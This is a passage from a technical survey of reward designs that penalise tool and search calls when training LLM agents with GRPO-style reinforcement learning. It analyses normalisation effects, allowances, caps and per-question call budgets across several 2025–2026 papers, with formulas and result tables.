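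One experiment in *TAR* varied the penalty weight p, using the rule from *MMSearch-R1* that multiplies a correct answer's reward by 1 − p if the agent searched at all. A 9-billion-parameter agent searched on 98.7% of test questions without the penalty, and on 42.9%, 44.9% and 41.0% with p at 0.05, 0.10 and 0.30. The search rate therefore barely changed when the weight increased sixfold. Accuracy was 53.3% without the penalty, and 50.5%, 50.5% and 50.1% at the three weights.

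The lemma predicts that pattern for all-correct groups, but it may have other causes. The search rate was also fairly insensitive to the weight of a gated penalty per query (46.8% at 0.01 and 40.1% at 0.15), in a run whose denominator the lemma does not directly cover. The search rate would also stay flat if searching helped either very little or a great deal on most questions, because few questions would then lie between the break-even points for a small penalty and a large one.

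### Charges that every trajectory pays

A penalty that is the same for every trajectory in a group has no effect. Subtracting a constant k from every reward lowers the mean by k but does not change the standard deviation or any reward's distance from the mean.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, train models to choose the best option from a table of ratings when each team member sees only part of the table. At each turn the model writes 16 candidate messages, and every candidate loses 0.05 for taking the turn. The researchers point out that this deduction cancels when they subtract the group mean, so it discourages neither speaking nor long messages. Their other deductions do have an effect. A candidate loses 0.10 if it asks for a rating the agent already has, and since only some candidates do this, the deduction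 lowers their scores relative to the others. A message also loses 0.01 for each rating it reports, and they apply this deduction without subtracting a group mean.

For a search agent, the cancellation means that only the difference from the group's average number of calls matters. A correct trajectory with 20 calls gets a positive advantage if the other correct trajectories average 25. A habit such as sending each query twice lowers a trajectory's advantage only if another trajectory in the group omits it. If the agent shows the habit in 99% of its attempts, only about 8% of groups of eight contain an attempt without it. If all eight attempts in such a group are correct and differ only in that one lacks the habit, that attempt gets an advantage of +2.65.

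### Leaving the price unscaled

The most direct remedy is to subtract the mean and skip the division, as a GRPO variant called Dr. GRPO does. The advantage from a penalty is then −β(z_i − z̄), which is proportional to the weight in every group. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested this change on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that learned to call tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the required output format. Over five runs, the version without the division learned correct calls better than standard GRPO and about as well as the paper's own method, but its format reward failed to converge. Neither reward penalized calls, so the result suggests only that removing the division can harm other parts of the reward.

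Peng and colleagues keep the division for the outcome and remove it for the price. If O_j is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and P_j is the net price of the trajectory's calls, their advantage is

$$\hat{A}_j = \frac{O_j - \bar O}{\max\{\text{std}(O),\, 0.15\}} + (P_j - \bar P)$$

In the example with eight correct trajectories, a penalty of 0.05 now gives the four searchers an advantage of −0.025, and a penalty of 0.5 gives them −0.25. Peng and colleagues set the penalty term to zero in groups with no correct answer. In groups with both correct and wrong answers, the penalty has less effect than the reward formula suggests, because the division widens the gap between a correct and a wrong answer from 1 to between 1.9 and 2.8 but leaves the penalty unchanged.

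The experiment isolated the effect of this change by keeping the rest of the penalty the same. Each call subtracts 0.05 from the reward unless a test finds that the agent needed the image and used it, in which case the call can earn a bonus. All the reinforcement-learning runs started from the same model. V* is a benchmark on finding small details in large images.

| Training | Average accuracy, seven benchmarks | Calls per question, V* | Calls that failed the test, V* |
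|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only (starting point) | 65.0% | 2.68 | 88.2% |
| Outcome reward only | 68.9% | 1.84 | 82.1% |
| Price added, whole reward divided | 64.5% | 0.78 | 62.5% |
| Price added, price not divided | 76.1% | 1.78 | 31.4% |

Adding the penalty with the usual division left the agent less accurate than training with no penalty, and slightly less accurate than before training. The same penalty without the division produced the best agent, which made about as many calls as the outcome-only agent but far fewer that failed the test. The 11.6-point difference is much larger than the variation between three runs of the full method, whose average accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.4 points.

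However, these two runs differed in more than the division. Peng and colleagues note that the combined version had no lower limit on its denominator, whereas the other version had a limit of 0.15 for the outcome. A limit of 0.15 on the combined denominator would have weakened the penalty in all-correct groups. In the example above, it would have changed the searchers' advantage at a penalty of 0.05 from −1 to −0.17. The penalty also applies to wrong answers, and Peng and colleagues describe no exception for all-wrong groups in the combined version. Some of the fall to 0.78 calls may therefore come from groups in which the wrong answer with the smallest penalty received a strong positive advantage. The test establishes that the usual division was harmful with this penalty, but a lower limit on the denominator might have been enough to fix the problem.

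When Peng and colleagues varied the penalty without dividing it, the number of calls changed gradually. On V*, the agent made 2.20 calls per question at a penalty of 0.02, 1.78 at 0.05 and 1.50 at 0.10. Accuracy was highest at 0.05, where it reached 89.5%, compared with 86.4% at 0.02 and 86.9% at 0.10.

### Normalising accuracy and cost separately

Another remedy divides both parts of the reward, but each by its own standard deviation. Yan and colleagues call their version Hierarchical Decoupled Policy Optimization (HDPO). They used it to train Metis, an 8-billion-parameter agent that answers questions about images and can run code or search. The accuracy advantage is the usual GRPO one, over all trajectories in the group. For efficiency, a correct trajectory with T calls earns

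$$R^{\text{tool}} = \frac{1}{T+1}$$

and HDPO compares it only with the other correct trajectories. It subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. Wrong trajectories get an efficiency advantage of 0, as does everyone when fewer than two trajectories are correct. The training loss then adds the two parts, with a weight of 1 for accuracy and 0.15 for efficiency.

The restriction to correct trajectories matters because wrong answers, if included with an efficiency reward of 0, would pull the mean down and make almost any correct trajectory look efficient. For example, with four wrong answers, two correct answers without a search (reward 1) and two correct answers with one search (reward 0.5), the mean would be 0.375, so even the trajectories with a search would be above it.

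HDPO applies its weight after the division, so the weight does not cancel. The next table shows each method's gap in advantage between a correct trajectory with no search and a correct trajectory with one search, when half of the correct trajectories include a search.

| Method | Gap, 4 of 8 correct | Gap, 8 of 8 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO, gated cost 0.05 | 0.10 | 2.00 |
| Standard GRPO, gated cost 0.005 | 0.01 | 2.00 |
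| Peng and colleagues, cost 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| HDPO, weight 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Under HDPO, the efficiency pressure no longer jumps when the last answer in a group becomes correct. Its share of the training signal still grows as the agent improves, because more groups are all-correct, and in those groups the accuracy advantage is zero and only the efficiency advantage remains. The share also grows when the penalty is centred on the group mean but not divided by the standard deviation.

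The size of a saving still cancels out within the efficiency part. If half the correct trajectories make 20 calls and half make 21, their efficiency advantages are +1 and −1 before weighting, the same as if half had made no calls and half had made one. If only one of eight correct trajectories searches, its efficiency advantage is still −2.65, or −0.40 after weighting.

The formula 1/(T + 1) also penalises the first call most heavily. It falls by 0.5 between no calls and one, but only by about 0.04 between ten calls and twenty. For three correct trajectories with 0, 1 and 9 calls, HDPO gives advantages of +1.27, −0.09 and −1.18 before weighting. A linear penalty per call, normalised in the same way, would give +0.83, +0.58 and −1.41. HDPO therefore mildly discourages the trajectory with one call, which the linear penalty would encourage. This suits an agent that uses tools by reflex on questions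 it could answer directly, but is less suited to one that needs several searches and sometimes gets stuck in a long loop.

Yan and colleagues report that tool use fell from 98% under standard GRPO to 2% with HDPO in one comparison. They also varied the efficiency weight and measured accuracy on five benchmarks, of which the table gives three and the average of all five:

| Efficiency weight | V* | HRBench-8K | CharXiv (reasoning) | Average of five |
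|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard GRPO, no penalty) | 88.7% | 79.2% | 51.0% | 75.4% |
| 0.10 | 88.0% | 81.0% | 52.7% | 76.5% |
| 0.15 | 91.1% | 82.0% | 54.1% | 77.7% |
| 0.20 | 87.4% | 80.5% | 51.5% | 75.8% |

On these tasks, average accuracy was higher with each penalty than without one. But the ablation doesn't test the design Yan and colleagues criticise, which adds the same efficiency reward to accuracy before the division, so it cannot show that separating the two parts caused the gain. The best weight is also in a narrow range. Raising it from 0.15 to 0.20 removed most of the improvement, although Yan and colleagues had argued that an unstable weight is a fault of the combined reward. Some of the variation is probably noise, since V* has only about 190 questions and a three-point difference is about six of them.

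Liu and colleagues propose a more general version, GDPO, for any number of rewards. It normalises each reward within the group, adds the weighted results, and then normalises the sum over the whole training batch. With two trajectories and two yes-or-no rewards, standard GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 whether the better trajectory earns one reward or both. Before the batch normalisation, GDPO gives −1.41 and +1.41 when the better trajectory earns both.

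The final step can bring back part of the original problem. Suppose a share f of the groups in a batch has mixed outcomes, the number of calls varies in every group, and the two advantages are uncorrelated. The accuracy advantage then has variance f over the batch, and the cost advantage has variance w², where w is its weight. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation changes the effective weight of the cost to

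$$\frac{w}{\sqrt{f + w^2}}$$

At w = 0.15, this is about 0.15 when every group is mixed, 0.43 when one group in ten is mixed, and 1 when no groups are mixed. For an agent close to perfect accuracy, the penalty would again hardly depend on its weight.

*GDPO* did not test a penalty for calls. Its closest test was mathematics with a limit on response length. There, models of 1.5 and 4 billion parameters scored up to 6.3% and 2.3% higher, respectively, on a competition benchmark than with GRPO, and more of their responses stayed short. Liu and colleagues also found that a model may pursue an easy reward at the expense of a hard one even when the hard one has a larger weight. Letting the model earn the easy reward only after it met a threshold on the hard one worked better. Making no calls is very easy, which is another argument for a correctness gate.

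### Dropping groups with equal outcomes

A designer can also remove the groups in which the weight cancels. Before training, Yan and colleagues sampled eight answers to each question and kept only the questions with both correct and wrong answers. Peng and colleagues removed the questions that the starting model never answered correctly in eight attempts, and half of those it answered correctly every time. Neither team tested the effect of this filter on its own.

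A filter applied before training becomes outdated as the agent improves, and even at the start it lets through questions that can produce all-correct groups. A question with seven correct answers out of eight passes the filter, but if the agent's true success rate is 7/8, a group of 16 trajectories will be all correct about 12% of the time. Checking each group during training avoids this, provided the check uses only outcomes. Some software drops groups whose total rewards are all equal, as the combined version in Peng and colleagues' test did. When the reward includes a penalty, an all-correct group with different numbers of calls has unequal totals, so it passes that check and the division then scales its penalty up to full strength.

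Dropping all-correct groups also removes the questions on which the agent could most safely make fewer calls. Mixed groups still put some pressure on the agent to make fewer calls, but they come from questions it sometimes gets wrong, where an extra search is more likely to help.

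## Free allowances and limits on the total penalty

A flat per-call cost starts with the first call, which is often the most useful one, and has no upper limit. A free allowance of k calls delays the charge, and a penalty cap C stops it from growing. With both in place, the total charge for N calls is

$$\text{charge}(N) = \min\big(C,\ \lambda \max(0,\, N - k)\big)$$

With no free allowance (k = 0) and no limit on the total penalty, the formula reduces to the flat penalty. People use "cap" to mean the free allowance, the limit on the total penalty, or a limit on the number of calls. The environment enforces the call limit, so it does not appear in the formula.

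### What the next call costs

With a free allowance of k calls, the total penalty stays at zero through the kth call, then rises by λ per call without limit. With a penalty cap of C and no allowance, the total rises by λ per call from the first call and stops rising after C/λ calls, so later calls add no penalty. A call limit of L doesn't change the penalty for the first L calls, but the environment refuses the next call or ends the trajectory instead of penalizing it.

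Free allowances and penalty caps both leave some wasteful calls unpenalised. An agent with ten free calls can send the same query ten times without penalty, and once the total penalty reaches its cap, further calls add nothing to it. A call limit ends any loop, even in a failed attempt, but it also cuts off useful searches and gives the agent no reason to use fewer calls than the limit.

An allowance also keeps GRPO from magnifying a small penalty on easy questions, because the penalty produces no signal when all eight trajectories in a group are correct and within the allowance. But if one of the eight makes even one call beyond the allowance, it gets the full advantage of −2.65.

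### RetroAgent

RetroAgent combines all three mechanisms. Zhu, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *RETROAGENT*, trained this 4-billion-parameter model to plan how to synthesise a molecule. The agent works backwards, splitting the target into simpler molecules until only compounds that suppliers sell remain. One tool sends a molecule to a prediction model, which returns up to 20 candidate reactions. Other tools apply the chosen reactions, list the molecules still unsolved, or look up chemical properties. The reward is

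$$r = \begin{cases} 1 - \delta_N - \delta_D + p & \text{if the agent completes a route} \\ -1.5 & \text{if it never makes a valid tool call} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$$\delta_N = \min\big(0.3,\ 0.02 \max(0,\, N - 20)\big)$$

Here N counts calls to the prediction model only. The charge δ_D has the same form, with the depth of the route in place of N, and p subtracts 0.05 for each turn with a tool error or no valid call. For a route of at most 20 steps and no faulty turns, the charge works out as follows:

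| Prediction calls so far | Charge so far | Cost of the next call | Reward for a completed route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| 27 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.86 |
| 34 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.72 |
| 35 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 60 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.70 |

The penalty reaches its cap at 35 calls, so later calls add nothing to it. Exact repeats are never penalized, because when the agent queries the same molecule again, the environment returns the stored candidates and adds nothing to the budget. The penalty therefore discourages wide searching rather than repetition. The cap on the depth penalty never takes effect, because the environment limits routes to 30 steps and δ_D cannot exceed 0.2.

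Designers accept that calls past the cap go unpenalized because the cap keeps the score for a success with many calls well above the score for a failure. A completed route scores at least 0.5 before deductions for faulty turns, while an incomplete one scores −1. An agent that has made 35 calls and still has an unsolved molecule loses nothing by making another, and it fails if it stops. *Search-G1* explicitly gives this reason for capping its own penalty, which keeps the score for every correct answer above that for any wrong one.

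RetroAgent would keep that order even without the cap. Training attempts last at most 90 turns, so at one call per turn an uncapped penalty could not exceed 1.4, and a completed route would score at least −0.6 before deductions for faulty turns. The cap changes how a long success compares with the rest of its group. Suppose six of eight trajectories complete a route within the allowance, one completes it after 55 calls, and one fails. With the cap, the long success scores 0.7 and gets an advantage of −0.02, so it has little effect on training. Without the cap, it would score 0.3 and get an advantage of −0.54, so training would discourage the successful search.

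The cap protects the long success here only because the group includes a failed trajectory. If the other seven trajectories all succeeded within the allowance, the long success would get an advantage of −2.65 with or without the cap.

### What the RetroAgent results show about the charge

On USPTO-190, a benchmark of 190 difficult molecules, RetroAgent solved 53.3% in a single attempt, and Retro-R1, an earlier agent with 7 billion parameters, solved 50.0%. On 1,000 drug-like molecules from the ChEMBL database, RetroAgent solved 73.8% and Retro-R1 solved 68.5%. Conventional search still did better on USPTO-190 when it could make many calls. With 500 prediction calls per molecule, PDVN solved 92.1% and RetroAgent, over repeated attempts, solved 85.1%.

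Most of this performance comes from factors other than the penalty. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 4.4% of molecules in one attempt, and a trained version that could apply only one reaction at a time solved 40.6%. Zhu and colleagues also trained versions with different penalties. The last three columns show the share of molecules solved within a fixed number of prediction calls, using as many attempts as those calls allowed.

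| Penalties in training | One attempt | 50 calls | 100 calls | 200 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls and depth | 53.3% | 58.4% | 70.5% | 78.6% |
| Calls only | 51.2% | 55.0% | 64.8% | 73.8% |
| Depth only | 50.8% | 53.7% | 64.6% | 74.1% |
| Both, with rates and caps doubled | 48.3% | 56.0% | 68.3% | 75.6% |

Removing the charge for calls lowered single-attempt success by 2.4 points, less than the standard deviation of 2.65 points over five runs of the version without the charge. Those runs probably differ only in the order in which the environment listed its candidates, so they do not measure how much results would vary between training runs. At fixed budgets the loss was larger, between 4.5 and 5.9 points. If the charge had helped mainly by saving calls, its benefit should have been larger at 50 calls than at 200, but it was about the same at both. The comparison does not include calls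 per attempt, so it cannot show directly whether the charge reduced them.

Doubling the penalties lowered single-attempt success by 5 points, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to the agent becoming more conservative. The doubled version solved fewer molecules per attempt but still beat both single-penalty versions at every fixed budget, which is consistent with making fewer calls per attempt. Doubling both penalties leaves the advantages unchanged in groups where every attempt succeeds without a faulty turn, so the difference must come from other groups or from chance.

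The penalty probably applied to few attempts. By the end of training, the average attempt took about 27 turns. The paper prints two successful attempts in full, one with 4 predictions in 11 turns and the other with 5 in 14. At that rate, 27 turns would contain about 10 predictions, half the allowance. The average reward settled around 0.75, close to the 0.8 that a success rate of about 90% would have given without any deductions, which also suggests that few attempts were penalized.

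The agent also made fewer calls that carried no penalty. Calls to four tools that supply chemical information fell from about 11% of its calls at the start to almost none by step 10, although δ_N does not count them. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the prediction tool already returned enough information, since it marks which ingredients are for sale.

### One charge for any repeated search

The general formula gives the penalty in *Search-G1* when k = 1 and λ = C = 0.02. The first search adds no penalty, the second adds 0.02, and the third and fourth add nothing more. The environment allows at most four rounds, and the penalty applies only to correct answers.

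The penalty is small compared with the rest of the reward. A correct answer can earn up to 0.6 extra, depending on a score from 0 to 1 for how much it relies on retrieved evidence that the model could not have supplied from memory. A second search therefore increases the total reward if it raises this score by more than about 0.03.

Varying the size of the penalty gave a strange result on 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of questions that need facts from several articles. The figures are averages over four training runs.

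| Charge for repeated search | Searches per question, 3B model | Exact match, 3B | Searches per question, 7B model | Exact match, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.58 | 0.338 | 3.14 | 0.449 |
| 0.02 | 2.81 | 0.368 | 2.50 | 0.475 |
| 0.05 | 3.57 | 0.334 | 3.14 | 0.446 |

The first two rows quantify the earlier finding that the agent searched more and answered worse without the penalty. But at both model sizes, the larger penalty gave almost the same results as no penalty. A larger penalty on repeated searches gives the agent no direct reason to search more. *Search-G1* notes only that search counts need not rise or fall steadily with a coefficient once the agent is retrained. The 0.02 setting was also selected on validation questions, with a low search count as the final criterion, so its low count here may partly reflect that selection. The ablation is therefore weak evidence that the penalty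 itself caused the improvement.

The trained agent repeated its searches selectively. On HotpotQA questions that each model could answer from memory, the 3B agent searched more than once in 4.0% of its valid attempts, compared with 48.9% for a Search-R1 agent. On 2WikiMultiHopQA questions that the untrained model got wrong without searching, the figures were 60.5% and 80.9%. A penalty that is the same whether or not a search is needed is very unlikely to produce this difference alone. The reward also includes a bonus for correct direct answers, which grows with the estimated probability that the model knows the answer.

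### Separate allowances with no cap

*Dep-Search* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives each type of action its own allowance. Its agent can split a question into sub-questions, retrieve documents, read facts it stored earlier, or summarise its progress into that store. The first 10 retrievals and the first 8 decompositions carry no penalty. Each further retrieval is penalised by 0.1 and each further decomposition by 0.05, with no cap on the total. Reading the store is not penalised, so the agent can look up a stored fact there instead of retrieving it again.

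With no cap on the total penalty, a correct answer after 20 retrievals scores 0, the same as a wrong answer within the allowances. The penalty also applies to failed attempts, but the allowance limits the harm this does. If four failed trajectories make 4, 8, 10 and 14 retrievals, their rewards are 0, 0, 0 and −0.4, so training discourages only the longest one. If the penalty started at the first call, training would also favor stopping after 4 calls over stopping after 10. The training method doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, so it does not rescale the penalty.

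On questions that need several facts, the trained 7-billion-parameter agent averaged 3.2 to 8.2 retrievals and 1.8 to 3.4 decompositions, depending on the dataset. These averages are below the allowances, so the penalties affected only unusually long attempts.

Liu and colleagues tried other thresholds for *Dep-Search* and found the best score, 47.0 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, at 10 and 8. They say that lower thresholds discourage necessary retrievals and higher thresholds permit wasteful ones. The scores are hard to rely on because the same model, with the same stated thresholds, scores 45.2 on that benchmark in the main results and 43.5 in a comparison of ways to split questions. These differences are large enough to hide the effect of moving a threshold by a few calls.

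### Charging for density

A long answer may reasonably need more lookups than a short one. *RecaLLM* (Whitecross and Rahimi, 2026) allows for this in a model that copies passages from its own context while it reasons. Each copied passage, called a recall span, must match the source word for word. The model makes no outside calls, but it can copy too much, just as an agent can search too much.

For a response with N_s spans and N_t tokens, the density beyond the free spans is

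$$d = \frac{N_s - N_{\text{free}}}{N_t / 1024}$$

where N_free is between 2 and 6, depending on the task. The part of the reward that measures whether the model recalled the right evidence is then multiplied by

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{\max(0,\, d - 4)/4}$$

A response of 1,024 tokens with 4 free spans can contain 8 spans without a penalty. The recall reward halves at 12 spans and falls to a quarter at 16. If everything else about the response is perfect, the total reward is 1.00 at 8 spans, 0.78 at 12, 0.65 at 16 and 0.57 at 20, so each extra group of four reduces the total by less than the one before. The total for a correct answer never falls below about 0.44, so the formula effectively caps the penalty without an explicit limit. The most a wrong answer can receive is also about 0.44.

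Dividing by length lets the model avoid the penalty by writing more. If it spreads 12 spans over 2,048 tokens instead of 1,024, the penalty disappears, even if the additional text is padding. The maximum length of 4,096 tokens in training limits how much text it could add.

Over training, the average number of spans per response fell from 20–40 to 5–7, while the model recalled more of the relevant evidence. Whitecross and Rahimi did not test the density penalty separately. When they removed the whole recall reward, including the penalty, the model stopped using recall on several types of task instead of overusing it. Some of the drop in spans might therefore have happened without the density penalty.

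### A cap on the charge for errors

*ToolSciVer* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) caps the total penalty for faulty calls. Its agent checks scientific claims against tables, charts and figures, using tools that extract a row, read a chart or enlarge a region. After weighting, the penalty is 0.02 for the first malformed call and 0.01 for each later one. For calls that fail when the tool runs, it is 0.03 for the first and 0.015 for each later one. An attempt that contains an error and ends without a valid answer loses another 0.04. The total penalty cannot exceed 0.15.

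The penalty for the first error is twice that for each later one, so the strongest incentive is to avoid errors altogether. Nine failed calls reach the cap, and a tenth would add no penalty. The reward also assumes a limit of five tool calls per attempt. If the environment counts faulty calls toward that limit, the total penalty can reach at most 0.135 and the cap never applies. This term does not penalize repeated valid calls. Zhou and colleagues handle excess calls with a separate factor that depends on how many calls the group's correct attempts needed.

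### Charges that rise with each extra call

In all the rules described so far, the penalty per call stays the same or shrinks after the first penalized call. It grows in the rule that Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde (2026) use to score shopping assistants in *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification*. They evaluated eight open models with it in 160 simulated conversations each but trained no agent on it, so their results don't show how an agent would adapt to a growing penalty.

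With each message, the program that plays the customer lists the tool calls it expects from the assistant. A judge model excuses additional calls that were justified. The remaining extras add a weight w to the denominator of the turn's score:

$$s = \frac{\text{expected calls that the assistant made}}{\text{expected calls} + w}$$

Read-only lookups have a free allowance, but changes to the shopping cart do not, because an unwanted item in the cart does more harm than an unnecessary search. Within each category, every extra call adds more to the penalty than the one before it.

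The score can fall by less with each extra call even as the weights rise. Suppose the assistant makes both of two expected calls, and successive extra calls add weights of 1, 2 and 3 (invented values). The score goes from 1 to 0.67, 0.40 and 0.25, so the losses are 0.33, 0.27 and 0.15. However steeply the weights rise, a score that cannot drop below zero must eventually flatten out. The same applies to a training reward if a correct answer must always score higher than a wrong one, however many calls it uses. The total penalty then has an upper bound, so the penalty for each further call must shrink towards zero. The penalty per call can keep rising only if something else limits the number of calls.

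### Loops past the cap

A capped penalty cannot deter further calls once a loop has passed the cap, and a penalty that applies only when the final answer is correct exempts failed attempts. The table lists the added penalty for one more call late in a long loop, along with the limits that applied during training, where reported.

| Design | If the attempt succeeds | If it fails | What ends the loop |
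|---|---|---|---|
| RetroAgent | 0 after 35 calls | 0 | 90 turns, 56,000 tokens, or several turns without progress |
| *Search-G1* | 0 after 2 searches | 0 | Four rounds |
| Dep-Search | 0.1 after 10 retrievals | 0.1 after 10 retrievals | A step budget |
| RecaLLM | Shrinks towards 0 | Shrinks towards 0 | 4,096 tokens |

When Zhu and colleagues evaluated RetroAgent, two limits ended about 96% of the failed attempts on USPTO-190 and 94% of those on the ChEMBL molecules. One limit capped each attempt at 120 turns, and the other stopped the agent after five consecutive turns without a successful expansion. Not all of these attempts were loops, since a sensible search on a hard molecule can use all 120 turns. But the penalty on calls gave the agent no reason to end any of them sooner, because a failed attempt scores −1 regardless of how many calls it made.

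The reward of −1 for failure does not itself penalise looping either. In a method that normalises rewards within groups, multiplying all rewards by two and subtracting one changes no advantage. A reward of −1 for failure is therefore equivalent to a reward of 0 with every deduction from a success halved, so RetroAgent's deduction acts like 0.01 per call with a cap of 0.15. The failure penalty discourages looping only when there is a turn limit, because a loop can then use up turns that the agent needs to finish the route. Without a limit, an agent could make a thousand calls, complete the route and still score 0.7.

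When the number of calls is limited, a designer can also set the penalty per call low enough that the total reaches its cap only at the limit, which leaves no free calls past the cap. With 20 free calls, a limit of 90 and a cap of 0.3, each call after the twentieth would carry a penalty of 0.3/70, or about 0.004. *Search-G1* could likewise apply a third of its 0.02 penalty to each of the second, third and fourth searches. The drawback is a weaker incentive to avoid the first calls above the allowance, at least in groups with both successes and failures. Neither paper tested this alternative. Both varied the size of the penalty but kept its shape, so how often agents exploit the free calls past a cap remains unmeasured.

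## Charging only for calls beyond what the question needs

A free allowance exempts the same number of calls from the penalty on every question, although questions differ in how many they need. Under the break-even rule, a fixed penalty per search weighs most on questions that need many searches. At λ = 0.05 with a correctness gate, a correct answer scores at most 0.95 if the question needs one search and at most 0.70 if it needs six. When Tang and colleagues penalized each search by a fixed amount, searches fell sharply, accuracy dropped below that of an agent trained on outcome reward alone, and training collapsed around step 250.

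Several designs therefore give each question its own allowance. If N* is the number of calls the question needs, the basic form is

$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] \times \big(1 - \lambda \max(0,\, N - N^*)\big)$$

A correct answer that uses the fewest calls possible now scores 1 on both questions. But nobody knows N*, which depends on the agent as well as the question, so designers estimate it from the agent's successes, from attempts made without tools, or from labels in the dataset.

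### The fewest calls among correct attempts

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025) introduced Optimal Tool Call-controlled Policy Optimization (OTC) in *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently*. OTC's reward multiplies correctness (1 or 0) by a tool term, so a wrong answer earns nothing. When they added the two terms instead, the agent earned more by making fewer calls without answering correctly.

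The GRPO version uses the fewest calls in any correct attempt at the question, n, as its estimate of N*. It remembers n across passes through the training data and lowers it whenever the agent succeeds with fewer calls. After simplification, a correct attempt with m calls receives

$$r_{\text{tool}} = \begin{cases} \cos\left(\dfrac{m\pi}{2m + c}\right) & \text{if } n = 0 \\[2ex] \sin\left(\dfrac{m\pi}{m + n}\right) & \text{if } n > 0 \end{cases}$$

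where a larger c makes the charge gentler. Wang and colleagues set c to the call limit, which was four in the search experiments. That gives these rewards for a correct answer:

| Calls made | n = 0 | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | – | – | – |
| 1 | 0.87 | 1.00 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 1.00 | – |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.97 |

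The penalty for the first unneeded call is 0.13 on a question that needs at most one call, but only about 0.03 on a question that needs three.

The PPO version has no such reference because PPO does not compare attempts within a group, so every question gets the cosine in the n = 0 column. A correct answer scores 0.59 after three searches, even if it needed all three. A second search lowers the score for a correct answer from 0.87 to 0.71, so it raises the expected reward only if it makes a correct answer at least 22% more likely in relative terms. OTC-PPO is therefore closer to a fixed penalty on all calls than to a penalty on excess calls.

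Wang and colleagues compared both versions with Search-R1. Each cell gives the figure for Search-R1 and then for OTC.

| Model and algorithm | Exact match, Natural Questions | Calls | Exact match, HotpotQA | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, PPO | 0.403 → 0.355 | 1.74 → 1.01 | 0.279 → 0.260 | 1.72 → 1.03 |
| 3B, GRPO | 0.404 → 0.444 | 1.43 → 1.01 | 0.312 → 0.365 | 1.80 → 1.39 |
| 7B, PPO | 0.449 → 0.446 | 3.28 → 1.04 | 0.380 → 0.383 | 3.74 → 1.46 |
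| 7B, GRPO | 0.399 → 0.444 | 1.70 → 0.99 | 0.341 → 0.366 | 2.11 → 1.01 |

The best-known result for OTC, and its largest cut in tool calls (68.3%), comes from the 7B PPO agent on Natural Questions, which does not use the per-question reference. That agent lost almost no accuracy, but the 3B PPO agent lost nearly five points on the same benchmark. The GRPO agents gained accuracy on both benchmarks. Some of the reduction in calls may come from the prompt, which Wang and colleagues changed to instruct the OTC agents to call tools only when necessary.

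The OTC paper also proposed a measure called tool productivity, the number of correct answers divided by the total number of calls. With OTC, the 7B PPO agent's productivity on Natural Questions rose from 0.136 to 0.429. The measure grows without limit as calls approach zero, so it can favour an agent that almost never uses tools. A 7B model trained without search answered 27.0% of these questions correctly. If it kept that accuracy and made one search for every ten questions, its productivity would be 2.7, about six times that of the OTC agent.

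### Whether OTC costs accuracy

Fang and Sun (2026), in *AdaTIR*, report that OTC lowers exact match by 14.2% on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. This is weak evidence against OTC, because the 14.2% is a relative drop, from 23.3% to 20.0%, which is one problem out of 30. The result also does not appear to come from a new training run, since their OTC figures are identical to those Wang and colleagues published and they note that OTC's code is not public. Their own agent scored 26.7%, but it and its baseline could make only one call per problem, while the OTC agent could make three.

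AdaTIR estimates how hard a question is instead of how many calls it needs. It penalizes a correct attempt for its calls only if more than 20% of the attempts in the group are correct. The penalty starts at the first call and grows with the sine of the share of the call limit used. Another rule limits how much the penalty can change an attempt's advantage, which addresses the magnified penalties in groups where every answer is correct.

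Fang and Sun's 7B agent cut its calls on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 0.83 to 0.02 per question, while accuracy rose from 91.0% to 92.8%. On the harder AIME 2024 problems, calls fell less, from 2.02 to 1.45, and accuracy rose from 33.8% to 37.1%. In a small test on search questions with a 3B model, calls fell from 1.00 to 0.95. That baseline already searched almost exactly once per question, so the agent could save calls only by not searching.

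Two other teams did retrain agents with OTC. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (Chen, Zong and colleagues, 2026) compared OTC with outcome-only training, and *CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared it with the untrained model. GAIA is a benchmark of assistant tasks that often require many steps and several tools.

| Model and questions | Accuracy, comparison | Accuracy, OTC | Calls, comparison | Calls, OTC |
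|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, one search usually enough | 55.0% | 54.9% | 1.41 | 1.02 |
| Qwen3-4B, several searches | 45.4% | 41.3% | 3.16 | 2.06 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, one search usually enough | 54.0% | 53.9% | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, several searches | 43.2% | 40.7% | 3.77 | 1.56 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, HotpotQA | 45.2% | 30.6% | 2.89 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, GAIA | 27.5% | 28.1% | 8.27 | 4.14 |

OTC barely lowered scores on questions that one search usually answers. On short questions that need several searches, it lowered them by 2.5 to 14.6 points, even though a per-question reference should protect those questions. The GAIA result is less reassuring than it looks, because outcome-only training might have raised accuracy above the untrained model's 27.5%.

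The reward formula may be one reason for the losses. Suppose an agent answers a question correctly 50% of the time after one search and 65% of the time after three. Once one attempt succeeds after a single search, n becomes 1 and a correct answer after three searches scores 0.71. The expected reward is then 0.65 × 0.71 = 0.46 for three searches and 0.50 for one. Training therefore pushes the agent to stop after one search, which lowers its accuracy by 15 percentage points.

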